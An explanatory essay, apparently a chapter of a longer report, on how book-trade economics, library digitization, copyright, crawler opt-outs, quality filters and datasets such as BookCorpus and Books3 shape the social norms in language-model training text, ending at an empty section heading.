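Most books have few readers. In Waldfogel's Goodreads data, the average title had about 13 readers a year, but the median title had only one. A few successes pay for many failures, and publishers can't reliably tell them apart beforehand. Publishers can respond by publishing many different books or by publishing more of whatever has sold before. The second approach favors genres such as romance and crime, whose readers want a familiar kind of story again and again.

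Waldfogel compared Amazon sales of books by year of publication and found that romance and young-adult fiction gained sales faster than most genres. Women wrote 78% of the romance titles and accounted for 80% of romance sales, but they wrote 11% of the titles in engineering and transport. A corpus that gained romance and lost engineering manuals would therefore gain writing by women, mostly about love.

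Romance novels supply an enormous amount of text about courtship, and their readers expect the couple to end up together. The author may fully approve when a heroine leaves a dull fiancé early in the book, but if she leaves the hero, she usually has to return to him. Romance is also one of the largest genres among the self-published novels in BookCorpus. Including more romance novels would add evidence about norms such as those for breaking off an engagement, but not much variety.

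Genres also differ in price. Researchers at Queens College in New York studied two million titles published in North America between 2002 and 2012, and Quartz published some of their averages. Among traditionally published fiction, mysteries averaged $25.35, thrillers $18.06 and romances $13.65. Women wrote 86% of the romances, 45% of the mysteries and 28% of the thrillers. Across all genres, books by women cost 45% less than books by men. Within the same genre, the gap was 9%, so most of the overall gap came from the genres women published in.

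Price affects which books a publisher can afford to issue. A romance has to sell almost twice as many copies as a mystery to bring in the same revenue, though it can match the mystery's profit with fewer sales if it costs less to produce. For the same sales, a corpus weighted by revenue will contain less romance than one weighted by copies sold.

### Publishing without a publisher

When Amazon launched its first Kindle in 2007, it also opened a self-publishing service that let authors upload e-books and sell them directly. Authors no longer had to persuade a publisher that a book would earn back the cost of editing, printing and shipping, and they could set their own prices. Some self-published books became bestsellers. The Queens College researchers found that self-published books by women were also cheaper than those by men, although the gap was narrower than in traditional publishing.

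E-books are cheap to publish, so many appear that no publisher would have risked money on. Self-publishing may therefore bring in authors whom editors used to turn away, and opinions that editors thought unsellable. But self-published authors still need literacy and time to write, and those who depend on the income have the same reason as Emma Marshall to write quickly in a popular genre.

Self-published books are hard to count because many of their authors never obtain a book identification number or register a copyright. Bowker, the company that issues the numbers in the US, recorded 2.74 million new books in 2023 and 2.37 million in 2024. A researcher who relied on Bowker's records or on copyright registrations would have missed the largest recent change in the book trade, the growth of self-publishing.

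### Machine-written books

That change began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Amazon's monthly e-book releases had risen slowly, from 80,000–100,000 in 2020 to about 120,000 by late 2022. By late 2025 they had reached about 300,000, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. One month's releases now number about five times the highest estimate of novels published in the British Isles from 1789 to 1919.

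In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran AI-detection software on more than 50,000 randomly chosen titles. The software found almost no AI text in books released through 2022, which suggests it rarely mistook human writing for AI text. The share of new releases with detected AI text then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. The number of new books without it stayed roughly stable, so books with detected AI text account for most of the growth in releases.

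AI books attract far fewer readers per title than other books. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. The rest arises because inexperienced and less popular authors are more likely to use AI. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025. They estimate that AI books raised the benefit consumers got from new books, beyond what they paid, by about 7% in 2025, which is small compared with the tripling of releases.

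Machine-written fiction does find buyers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examined 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon from 2023 to 2026, none of which disclosed whether they contained AI text. Books in which detection software found more than 25% AI text made up a large share of the catalog and a smaller share of sales, but they still sold on a commercial scale. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated text when they upload a book, but doesn't tell customers what they report.

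These books may influence a training corpus even if they sell poorly, because a corpus can weight an unread romance as heavily as a bestseller. A machine-written book also complicates the distinction between selection and measurement error. A researcher can ask whether a Victorian novelist's account of a broken engagement matches what people in the novelist's circle believed. A novel that a model generated from a short prompt may mostly repeat attitudes the model learned from other books, and those attitudes may not belong to any identifiable group. How often such novels enter training corpora depends partly on developers, who can filter them out or exclude e-books altogether.

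### Did money change the norms on the page?

These counts all concern authors, titles and sales, and a change in who publishes may not change what books approve of. The number of novels by men grew greatly after 1815, and scholars had disagreed about whether this growth was concentrated in subjects such as war and the sea. Riddell and Betancourt examined the titles of novels published from 1800 to 1829 and found that the growth wasn't concentrated in military, nautical or historical novels, though titles are a crude guide to content.

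Direct evidence that buyers changed the morals of fiction is mostly individual cases. One of the clearest is that of James McGrigor Allan. In the 1860s Mudie refused his novel about the evils of priestly celibacy. Allan claimed that Mudie offered to circulate a new novel, and to make up for having rejected four earlier ones, if Allan wrote something fit for young people. Allan didn't publish another book until 1887. His account is hostile, and he gave it while asking a charity for money, but it describes a kind of pressure that a catalogue can't show.

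Pressure of this kind can also backfire. *Literary Censorship and the Victorian Novel*, a thesis on the same libraries, argues that 19th-century novelists responded to censorship by developing the novel into a socially subversive form rather than a more conservative one. George Moore, one of Mudie's fiercest critics, published cheap one-volume editions to get around the library. If the thesis is right, a moral standard imposed by booksellers could produce an unusual number of books that attack it, and a reader who took those books as typical would underestimate how many people accepted the standard.

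Sinykin and So have more recently argued that the shortage of comparable titles ("comps") by nonwhite authors pushes other nonwhite writers either to play up the ethnic themes that publishers expect or to write to a white standard. So's own research uses machine learning to examine how the dominance of white writers has shaped the way stories portray race. This is more direct evidence about the content of novels than a count of authors, but it doesn't show how much editors changed what writers wrote and how much they chose writers who already wrote that way.

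Publishers can also respond to readers who object. In an interview for Publishers Weekly's *Publishing's Culture Wars*, Adam Szetela, who has written a book on the subject, discusses two young-adult novels whose publication fell through in 2019 after critics on social media attacked their portrayals of slavery and the Kosovo War. The critics' disapproval clearly affected what was published, but they may not have shared most readers' views. It's also impossible to tell from these two cases how many other authors changed a scene to avoid the same treatment.

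A stronger test would compare fiction from before and after a sudden change in how publishers made their money, such as the one in Britain in 1894. That June, Mudie's and its main rival, W. H. Smith's library, set a maximum price per volume that made three-volume novels unprofitable, and the bibliography that Wade used contains none published in 1899. Researchers could compare how novels from the early and late 1890s judged the same conduct, such as breaking off an engagement. They would still have to separate the effect of the new format from changes in public opinion, perhaps by following authors who published both before and after the change.

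## What is preserved, digitized and legally available

A published book must survive in a library, be scanned and clear copyright before a developer can safely train a model on it. Losses at these stages would skew the social norms in training text only if they affected some kinds of writing more than others. To find out whether they do, researchers need a list of everything that publishers issued, and few such lists exist.

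### Novels of 1836 and 1838

In *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, Riddell and Bassett (2019) used bibliographies of every known novel first published in the British Isles in 1836 and 1838. They searched for all 94 novels from 1838 and a random sample of 32 from 1836 in Google Books, HathiTrust, the British Library's catalog and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library. They counted a novel as digitized only if they found every volume of its first edition, and 106 of the 126 novels (84%) met that standard.

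| Author | One volume | Two or more volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 19 of 28 (68%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| Men | 17 of 20 (85%) | 42 of 44 (95%) |
| Gender unknown | 5 of 9 (56%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

Some of these groups are small, so Riddell and Bassett used a statistical model to estimate the underlying rates for the late 1830s. The model gave a 99% probability that men's multivolume novels are digitized at a higher rate than women's one-volume novels. Among multivolume novels, the difference between men's and women's rates is too small to mean much.

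The law required publishers to send copies of new books to the British Library and to Oxford. Both libraries took part in early scanning projects, so in principle nearly every novel could have been scanned. Scanning crews also tended to scan whole shelves rather than select individual books. At the British Library, the author's gender made no apparent difference to whether a one-volume novel was scanned.

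Riddell and Bassett suspect that other libraries' collecting habits explain part of the pattern. A British first edition usually reached an American library only because someone thought it worth shipping, and the multivolume format carried prestige. Mudie's, the Victorian lending library, was also more selective about one-volume novels.

Scanning can also create gaps. The British Library had digitized none of the 37 multivolume novels from 1836 that the researchers looked up, but 20 of the 51 from 1838. They put the odds of this being chance at 1 in 13,000 and could not explain the gap. They searched the other collections for only 18 of the 37 novels and found at least 14, so a corpus drawn from several libraries can avoid some of the gaps in any one.

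These gaps probably have little effect on an overall estimate of a norm. In a sample of 200 novels from the digital libraries, about 37 would be one-volume novels by women, compared with 44 if the sample were drawn from all published novels. Suppose those novels were 20 percentage points more likely than the rest to approve of breaking off an engagement. Having too few of them would then lower the estimated approval rate by 0.7 points (3.5% of the sample times 20 points).

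The gaps matter more to anyone studying short novels. Riddell and Bassett counted religious, didactic and some juvenile fiction as novels, and cheap moral tales often came out in one volume. These tales tend to state rules of conduct outright, so the missing books may include some of the plainest evidence of what their authors approved of.

Coverage may also be worse for other kinds of books. Riddell and Bassett cite a 2011 study of 398 titles from the catalog of the Boston Athenæum, a private library, of which 59% were found in Google Books. The study covered no other digital library, and scanning has continued since.

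### Victorian newspapers

Far fewer newspapers have been scanned. *Whose news?* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) compares the British Newspaper Archive, a commercial website built on the British Library's collection, with *Mitchell's Newspaper Press Directory*, a guide for advertisers that listed each paper's price, district and declared politics. About 20% of British newspaper titles had been digitized by 2021. The proportion falls almost continuously for papers published after about 1860, because the press grew faster than the scanned sample.

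The scanned papers are also more partisan than the press as a whole. Liberal papers' share of the archive is about ten percentage points higher than their share of the directory, and Conservative papers are somewhat over-represented too. Papers that called themselves Neutral or Independent are under-represented, generally by around five points. Early scanning projects favored openly political papers, and later ones, led by different partners, partly corrected this. Private companies have often chosen what to scan, and Beelen and colleagues think they were probably guided more by commercial than scholarly considerations.

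This imbalance affects the subjects in the archive. The words that distinguished Liberal papers from the other political groups included "temperance", "liquor" and "evils", along with the names of Protestant denominations outside the Church of England. Conservative papers stood out for "bishop", "curate" and "gentry", and Neutral ones for sport. An archive with too many Liberal papers may therefore exaggerate how much the Victorian press worried about drink. But the researchers counted single words, which can't show what the papers said about drinking or whether readers agreed.

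Even a perfect sample of the directory would not represent the Victorian public. The large majority of people were working-class, but few papers were aimed specifically at them, and publishers had strong commercial reasons to reflect the outlook of the propertied classes. Radical papers are not under-represented in the archive compared with the directory, but the directory lists few of them. It also omits several suffragette publications that the archive includes.

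The software that turns page images into text made more errors on cheap papers than on expensive ones, perhaps because of poorer ink and paper. A developer who filters out garbled text would probably discard a larger share of the cheap papers' pages.

### Why mid-century books are scarce

The availability of 20th-century books depends more on copyright than on whether libraries kept them. In the United States, all books published before 1923 were in the public domain by 1998. That year Congress added 20 years to copyrights still in force, so a book from 1923 could remain protected until the end of 2018. The boundary stayed between 1922 and 1923 for two decades, so researchers could conveniently compare books on either side of it.

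In *How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared*, the legal scholar Paul Heald (2014) took a random sample of 2,266 fiction titles sold new on Amazon. The sample contained more books from the 1880s than from the 1980s. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a dip in Heald's data for books published from roughly 1930 to 1990. Heald's explanation is that anyone may reprint a book in the public domain, whereas a copyrighted book disappears from sale if its copyright owner sees no profit in reprinting it.

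Heald used WorldCat, a catalog that combines the records of 72,000 libraries, to estimate how many books publishers issued in each decade. *The Hole in Our Collective Memory*, on downes.ca, reports that WorldCat showed eight times as many books from the 1980s as from the 1880s, but Amazon had roughly the same number of titles from each decade. By that measure, a book from the 1880s was about eight times as likely to be on sale as one from the 1980s.

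The sampling method probably exaggerates this difference. Public-domain titles in Heald's study had on average four times as many editions as copyrighted ones, and a title with more editions is more likely to be drawn at random. *Don’t Blame Disposability on Copyright*, a critical post on the blog Illusion of More, points out that removing duplicate editions afterwards doesn't fix this. But even if public-domain titles were four times as likely to be drawn, a book from the 1880s would still be about twice as likely to be on sale as one from the 1980s after correcting for the bias.

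Liebowitz's *Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?* found that old bestsellers still under copyright sold more copies than those in the public domain. The study covered 2004 US sales of the ten bestselling novels of each year from 1895 to 1950, about 490 titles. Among titles that sold at least one new copy, those under copyright sold 8,799 copies on average, compared with 2,320 for those in the public domain. The medians were 178 and 7.5. Liebowitz suggests that a publisher with exclusive rights has a reason to promote an old book, because no rival can profit from the advertising.

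The copyrighted novels may also sell better because they are newer, or because readers can download public-domain novels for free. Liebowitz found little sign that newer titles sold better within either group. The sales advantage also did not grow as e-books spread. Copyrighted titles sold 3.8 times as many copies as public-domain titles on average in 2004 and 3.2 times as many in 2016. Neither check is conclusive, but free downloads can't explain much of the gap in 2004, when few people read books on a screen.

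The evidence on whether copyright keeps a book available at all is weaker. In 2004, 47.5% of the copyrighted bestsellers sold at least one new copy, compared with 41.1% of those in the public domain, a difference that was not statistically significant. A trade directory of books in print listed 54.5% of the copyrighted titles but 75.6% of the public-domain ones. Many of the listed editions existed mainly as offers from small firms to print a copy if anyone ordered one. Of 774 listed editions of these bestsellers, 480 sold nothing that year.

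The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they sampled different books. Heald sampled books for sale on Amazon, most of which had never been famous. Liebowitz sampled novels that had been among the most popular of their time, which publishers had the most reason to keep promoting. Even so, more than half of the copyrighted bestsellers sold no new copies in 2004, and ordinary novels of the same age probably did worse.

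Even a reprint that nobody buys can end up in a training corpus, and extra editions could give old classics more weight if the developer doesn't remove duplicates.

Some mid-century books lost copyright protection early because their owners didn't renew it after 28 years, as the law then required. Only three of the 180 later bestsellers that Liebowitz's assistants checked had lapsed this way. Owners of less successful books had less reason to renew, so the mid-century books that are free to copy probably include an unusual number of commercial failures. For those decades, a public-domain corpus might therefore favor books that sold poorly.

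### The dates of Harvard's scanned books

A collection of volumes scanned from Harvard's libraries and prepared for training AI has the same shortage. Cargnelutti and colleagues used catalog records to count the volumes by decade of publication.

| Decade | Volumes |
|---|---|
| 1850s | 48,188 |
| 1880s | 88,436 |
| 1900s | 131,338 |
| 1910s | 66,737 |
| 1920s | 22,601 |
| 1930s | 4,960 |
| 1950s | 3,274 |
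| 1980s | 2,433 |
| 2000s | 895 |

The collection has 13,232 volumes from the 18th century, 470,468 from the 19th and 243,977 from the 20th, but 81% of the 20th-century volumes date from before 1920. The seven decades from 1930 to 1999 together supply 23,301 volumes, barely more than the 1920s alone. There are 40 times as many volumes from the first decade of the 20th century as from the 1950s.

About a third of the collection has no usable date, partly because the team set periodicals aside, so these numbers are incomplete. Since they cover everything on Harvard's list, including volumes left out of the public release, the final copyright check can't have caused the shortage. More likely, copyright had already influenced which books the library and Google chose to scan.

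The years from 1880 to 1909 account for 45% of this collection's dated volumes, so a model trained only on it would get much of its text from that period. It would get very little from 1972, when American landlords misjudged one another's willingness to rent to unmarried couples. Its training text on broken engagements would include novels, sermons and reports of breach-of-promise lawsuits from a time when a jilted fiancée could sue for damages, but few books by people who grew up after such lawsuits had become rare.

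The subjects are also skewed. The team trained a small model to sort the volumes by topic from their catalog records. It assigned 24% to language and literature, 13% to law, 12% to philosophy, psychology and religion, 11% to science, and 5% to the social sciences. Legal and religious books often set out what people should do, so they are useful evidence of injunctive norms, at least those of judges and clergy, but poorer evidence of how often people obeyed.

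English accounts for 47% of the collection's volumes, German for 15% and French for 13%, and nearly all the rest are in other languages. A developer who kept only the English books would lose about half the collection. Keeping every language would mix the norms of several countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America.

Few developers of general-purpose models would train on old books alone, although some researchers train models on old text to study the past. More commonly, developers combine old books with web pages. This mixture includes plenty of writing from before the 1920s and from the last few decades, but much less from the years between. A model can still learn about the 1950s from web pages that describe them, but many of those pages were written decades later by people who may remember the period's norms selectively or mention mainly the ones that have since changed.

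### Buying and licensing books

Developers who want newer books have to buy them, license them or copy them without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the best-known US case on this question, three authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, including Books3. It had also bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, then cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper.

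In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, meaning a use that US law allows without the owner's permission. He also allowed Anthropic to scan the printed copies it had bought, but not to build a permanent library from pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The ruling came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges.

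If other courts agree, buying and scanning could do more than any other legal route to fill the mid-century gap. A developer needs only a copy of the book, not a deal with a copyright owner, who may be dead or impossible to find. Jotwell describes a second paper in which Heald compared Amazon's new books with the stock of a large used-book website. Used-book dealers offered many of the titles that were no longer sold new on Amazon. E-books were much less help, since fewer than 40% of popular books from 1923 to 1932 were available in that form.

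Buying used books favors titles that sold well, because a novel that sold a million copies is easy to find secondhand, while one that sold 500 may never come up for sale. A company buying in bulk would therefore probably collect more bestsellers and fewer small-press books than a library would. It would also miss self-published e-books that never appeared in print. Pirate libraries instead favor books that someone wanted to share and could easily copy.

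The settlement paid for past copying and did not give Anthropic a license for future training. It covered far fewer books than the company had downloaded, partly because the downloads included duplicates and partly because only books registered with the US Copyright Office qualified. Authors who had never registered their books, including many self-published writers, received nothing. This affects who gets paid for training text more than which text models are trained on, but it could influence who is willing to supply text later.

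Licensing favors owners who can sell a lot of text at once. In 2024 HarperCollins, one of the largest US publishers, agreed to let a technology company train models on some of its older nonfiction if the authors consented. OpenAI has signed agreements with news organizations including the Associated Press and News Corp. Such deals add professionally edited and usually recent text. AI companies are unlikely to license a forgotten novel from 1955, because finding its owner could cost more than the license is worth.

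### Websites that refuse crawlers

Publishers can also withhold text from AI training. A website's owner can post a file called robots.txt that lists pages automated crawlers should not collect, though compliance is voluntary. In mid-2023, many large publishers began using these files to exclude AI companies' crawlers.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a developer respects these refusals. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large set of web pages selected for educational value, and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the number of tokens by 8%. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly in news, science and technology, and health. The shares of news articles and science writing fell and the share of personal blogs rose, but the overall mix of topics and formats changed little.

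Removing the New York Times and other objecting sites slightly shifts the norms in the corpus toward what individuals choose to post and away from what editors choose to print. Bloggers aren't a random sample of the public either, and some of the editors' selection remains because other websites republish news articles. Before the removal, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a Times page, and afterward 0.267% still did.

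Fan and colleagues tested the effect on models by training two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full corpus and one from the reduced corpus. The models averaged 42.5% and 42.8%, respectively, on ten general tests. A third model, trained on the reduced corpus with pages from 1,158 news publishers also removed, scored 42.6%. The researchers think smaller websites and republished articles made up for most of what was lost.

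Medicine was an exception. The team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from medical sites that had disallowed crawlers. Including those pages raised its score on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of specialized factual claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Specialist knowledge may be harder to replace because fewer websites repeat it.

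None of these tests measured whether a model can identify what people approve of. The closest was Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. The model trained on the full corpus scored 40.4%, the one trained on a corpus that respected refusals scored 41.5%, and the one trained without news scored 40.5%. Guessing would score about 33%, so all three models were too weak for the test to reveal much. Even if a small change in the corpus didn't affect such scores, it might alter a model's answers on a subject that newspapers and bloggers treat differently.

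Sites' refusals to be crawled may affect the dates of the training text more than its topics. Common Crawl checks a site's robots.txt file only when it visits, so its archive still holds pages it collected before the site refused. A developer who uses the archive without checking for later refusals could have many of a newspaper's articles from before 2023 and few from after. If opinion on a question has changed since then, the model would be trained on that newspaper's older views alongside other people's newer ones.

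## What the book datasets behind language models contain

Developers of early language models took books from whatever large collection they could download and rarely described the contents. Other researchers later described them by examining copies of the files and testing what trained models had memorized. Most of this research dates from 2021 to early 2025 and covers models that developers have since replaced, but it is still the most detailed account of how the book trade's preferences got into training data. It also suggests that a dataset's contents are a poor guide to what a model memorizes.

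### Free novels from Smashwords

Around 2014, researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted software that could match movie dialogue to passages in the books behind the movies. They needed many novels to train it, so they built BookCorpus by downloading free books of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, which distributes self-published e-books. Developers later used BookCorpus to train more than thirty language models, including BERT and OpenAI's first GPT.

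The creators described the collection in one paragraph and a table of six statistics. Bandy and Vincent (2021) obtained the files from the creators' website and wrote the missing documentation in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. The creators had reported 11,038 books, but only 7,185 were unique. The files were sorted into sixteen genre folders, and a book listed under several genres had a copy in each. Six books had five copies each, so a model trained on every file would process them five times as often as a book with one copy.

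Bandy and Vincent compared the genres with those in a newer collection of free Smashwords books, made in 2020, and with those of all the books the site listed publicly in April 2021.

| Genre | BookCorpus | Free books, 2020 | All listed books, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 26.1% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Fantasy | 13.6% | 17.2% | 10.6% |
| Science fiction | 7.5% | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| New adult | 6.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
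| Adventure | 3.5% | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| Historical | 1.6% | 4.7% | 4.5% |

Romance is the largest genre in all three sets, and its share is highest in BookCorpus. How much higher it is than in the 2021 list is less certain than the table suggests. The 2021 list includes nonfiction, of which BookCorpus has very little. Romance makes up about 21% of the 2021 listings in BookCorpus's sixteen genres. The list also omits erotica, which the site hid by default, and dates from seven years after the original download.

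Bandy and Vincent connect the excess of romance to what sells. Self-publishing authors consistently find romance lucrative, especially "kinky" romance, so they write a lot of it, and some ends up among the free books. That would explain why romance is the biggest genre on Smashwords, but not why it had a larger share of BookCorpus than of the site. In 2020, romance's share of the free books was only slightly larger than its share of the whole site.

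One of the novels, *The Cop and the Girl from the Coffee Shop*, is tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on Smashwords and opens with a notice that it is for adults. Readers who choose it know what kind of story to expect and can enjoy it without taking it as advice. A model might learn the same distinction from the notice and the tags, but the creators of BookCorpus also distributed the dataset as two huge files of sentences with no genre labels.

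A few authors probably wrote much of the text. Among the free books on Smashwords in 2021, the 10% of authors who wrote the most supplied 59% of the words. Choosing free books may also have changed which religions appeared most often. Across the whole site, 2,671 books were tagged as being about Christianity and 1,305 about Islam, but the 2020 collection of free books had 154 about Christianity and 229 about Islam. These tags record a book's subject, so they don't show whether its author approved of either religion.

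### What a quality filter keeps

Books also influenced which web pages developers used, because OpenAI used them as one example of good writing when it built its filter for GPT-3. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter as a fairly simple program and ran it on high school newspapers. They trained it on 240 million words of approved text, a third each from Books3, Wikipedia and web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, and on 240 million words from a Common Crawl archive. The program learned to distinguish the two by their words and short phrases, and it classified about 92% of new documents correctly. An article's score was the program's estimate of the probability that it belonged with the approved text.

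The approved web pages were a narrow selection. In a public copy of that collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most. This probably helps explain why student opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food.

The differences between places were smaller. An article's average score rose by one point for every 14-point increase in the urban share of the county's population, or for every doubling of local home values. By the study's estimates, a school would score nearly nine points higher than another if its county's urban share was 50 points higher, its area's share of college graduates was 34 points higher, and its home values and enrollment were both four times as high. But the measured characteristics explained only about 14% of the variation between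 schools.

The filter's scores also matched other measures of quality poorly. Gururangan and colleagues found no difference between the scores of articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. On essays from an English-language exam, the scores were tied far more closely to the topic than to the examiners' marks. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored more than 50 points above those on any other topic, while essays about whether to travel in a group, which tended to include personal experiences, scored near the bottom. A developer who keeps only high-scoring pages may therefore lose many first-person accounts of what people did and how others reacted, which are some of the best evidence of everyday norms.

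Newer filters use other examples of good text, but they still change the mix of genres. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and personal blogs, and studied a widely used filter that selects pages for educational value. Choosing pages at random, but in the filter's proportions of topics and formats, reproduced up to 84% of the filter's improvement in test scores. Much of the filter's effect therefore came from favoring some kinds of writing over others.

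Wettig and colleagues also searched for the mix of topics and formats that would most improve scores on two popular tests. The best mix for exam questions had far more science, history and health, while the best mix for commonsense completion had more tutorials and more pages on hobbies and fashion. Combining the two mixes raised a small model's average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%. Its score on Social IQa, which covers everyday social situations, slipped from 49.9% to 49.3%, a drop that could easily be chance. Still, a developer who tunes a corpus to exam questions has no particular reason to expect it to become a better record of social life.

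### Guessing a deleted name

Outsiders can't open the training files of a closed model, but they can check what it remembers. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, did this with a test called name cloze. It works as follows:

1. Software finds a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that names one character and mentions no other person, place or organization.
2. The researchers replace the name with a blank.
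3. They tell the model that the passage was in its training data and ask for the missing name, a single word. The model has to guess even if it is unsure.
4. They repeat this for 100 passages from the book. The book's score is the percentage of names that the model gets right.

In a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, for example, a man and his family set out to plant yams after heavy rains have softened the land. The passage doesn't name the man, but GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo". One of the researchers took the same test without looking anything up and got every name wrong. Always answering "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time.

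The team tested 571 works of English-language fiction published between 1749 and 2020. The table gives average scores for GPT-4 and for the older model that powered ChatGPT at the time.

| Category | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Classics published before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy novels | 3.2% | 0.7% |
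| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Global Anglophone fiction | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Global Anglophone fiction (fiction in English from outside the United States and Britain) and novels by Black authors had the lowest scores, but GPT-4 had memorized little of most modern fiction, whoever wrote it. Bestsellers scored less than two points above novels by Black authors, and both were about 20 points below the classics. The 91 classics were mostly famous, so their high average doesn't show how much GPT-4 memorized of the thousands of forgotten novels from the same period.

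GPT-4's scores varied widely between books, with 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter novel and 62% on *Pride and Prejudice*. Chang and colleagues searched the web for short extracts from each book and found that books with more matches had higher scores. The correlation was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. Extracts from copyrighted books often appeared on Goodreads and on study websites such as Course Hero and LitCharts. Teachers who assign a novel may therefore increase its influence on a model, because students and study sites then quote it online.

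The audit found that romance dominates BookCorpus, but in these results GPT-4 reproduced few names from romance novels. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-4 was trained on BookCorpus, and the romance novels in the test were printed books that the team bought and scanned. The romance score also rests on perhaps twenty titles, since the 99 genre novels covered five genres. Still, the contrast shows why counting the books in a dataset isn't enough to tell what a model will memorize, since a large genre can consist of thousands of novels that are rarely quoted.

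Chang and colleagues found *Fifty Shades of Grey* in BookCorpus, although the dataset's creators had described its contents as the work of unpublished authors. Asked to name the missing character in passages from the bestseller, BERT was right 13% of the time, while it scored close to zero on almost every other book. GPT-4 scored 49% on *Fifty Shades*. BERT was presumably also trained on many other romance novels in BookCorpus, but few of them would have had as many readers quoting them elsewhere.

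A low score doesn't prove that romance had little influence on GPT-4 either. Name cloze measures memory of particular books, but a model probably learns norms more from what many books have in common than from one famous book. It could fail to fill in a single heroine's name and still learn from thousands of similar plots that jealousy is a sign of love.

Some evidence suggests that the books a model remembers well affect how it handles other books. When GPT-4 or ChatGPT guessed a name wrong, the wrong name was more likely to come from a book the model remembered well than from one it remembered badly. GPT-4's dates for passages were also off by an average of only 0.6 years for well-remembered books, but 14.5 years for the least remembered. A historian who tested the model only on *Pride and Prejudice* would greatly overestimate how well it understood the period's other novels.

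### Books3 and the less popular book

Famous books are both more likely to be in a dataset and more likely to be quoted elsewhere, so a high score could reflect either. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tried to separate the two using Books3, a dataset of about 196,000 books that a developer named Shawn Presser compiled from a pirate library called Bibliotik. Presser hoped to give others something like the book collections that leading companies were using. Books3 contained more than 30,000 titles from Penguin Random House and its imprints. Gururangan and colleagues had noted that the writers with the most books in it included American and British writers of romance, mysteries and children's books.

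The two economists assembled 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3, and ran name cloze on six models. About 70% of the books with a known genre were nonfiction, so the missing name could also be a place or an organization. Directly comparing the books in Books3 with the rest would have been misleading, because whoever uploaded books to the pirate library may have preferred popular ones.

Instead, Jia and Nagaraj used the year of publication as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the chance of receiving a treatment but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Almost 80% of Books3 dates from 2000 to 2019, with a peak in the early 2010s and a steep fall after 2018. A book from 2018 was therefore much more likely to be included than one from 2022, for reasons that had little to do with its quality. Jia and Nagaraj used each year's share of Books3 to predict whether a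 book was in the dataset, then tested whether books with a higher predicted chance of inclusion had higher scores.

Inclusion raised GPT-3.5's score by an estimated 2.8 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 2.3, against averages of 12% and 11%. The estimated increase was 1.0 to 1.3 points for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the larger of two Llama models. The smaller Llama model showed no measurable effect.

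Including a book in the training data made more difference if the book had few reviews on Goodreads. This is probably because a model can learn about a popular book from summaries, reviews and quotations, but may have no other source for an obscure one. If models pick up attitudes in the same way, adding another copy of *Jane Eyre* to a corpus would change a model's attitudes less than adding a novel that nobody discusses online.

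The method assumes that a book's publication year affects the score only through Books3, which is doubtful. A book from 2022 has had less time to attract online discussion than one from 2018, and it may have appeared after the developer finished collecting text. Jia and Nagaraj adjusted for the number of reviews and ratings, and the estimates barely changed. But other pirate collections may also have had the most books from the same years as Books3, in which case they account for some of the effect. For the most popular books, the estimated effect was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. Having the full text seems unlikely to make a model worse at recalling it, so publication year may be affecting the scores in some other way.

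In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag accepts that Books3 left a measurable trace but objects to calling a name cloze score "performance". Supplying a deleted name is very close to the pretraining task, so the score is unusually sensitive to whether a model has seen the exact text. Sag argues that it reveals almost nothing about whether the model can summarize, translate or reason. No instrumental variable can fix this, because the problem is what the test measures. Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test narrow.

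Sag's objection applies equally to norms. If a model can supply Okonkwo's name, it was probably trained on passages from *Things Fall Apart*, or at least on quotations from them. That doesn't show whether the model learned how Okonkwo's neighbors judged him, or whether it applies their judgments to anyone outside the novel.

### The mixtures of 2025 and 2026

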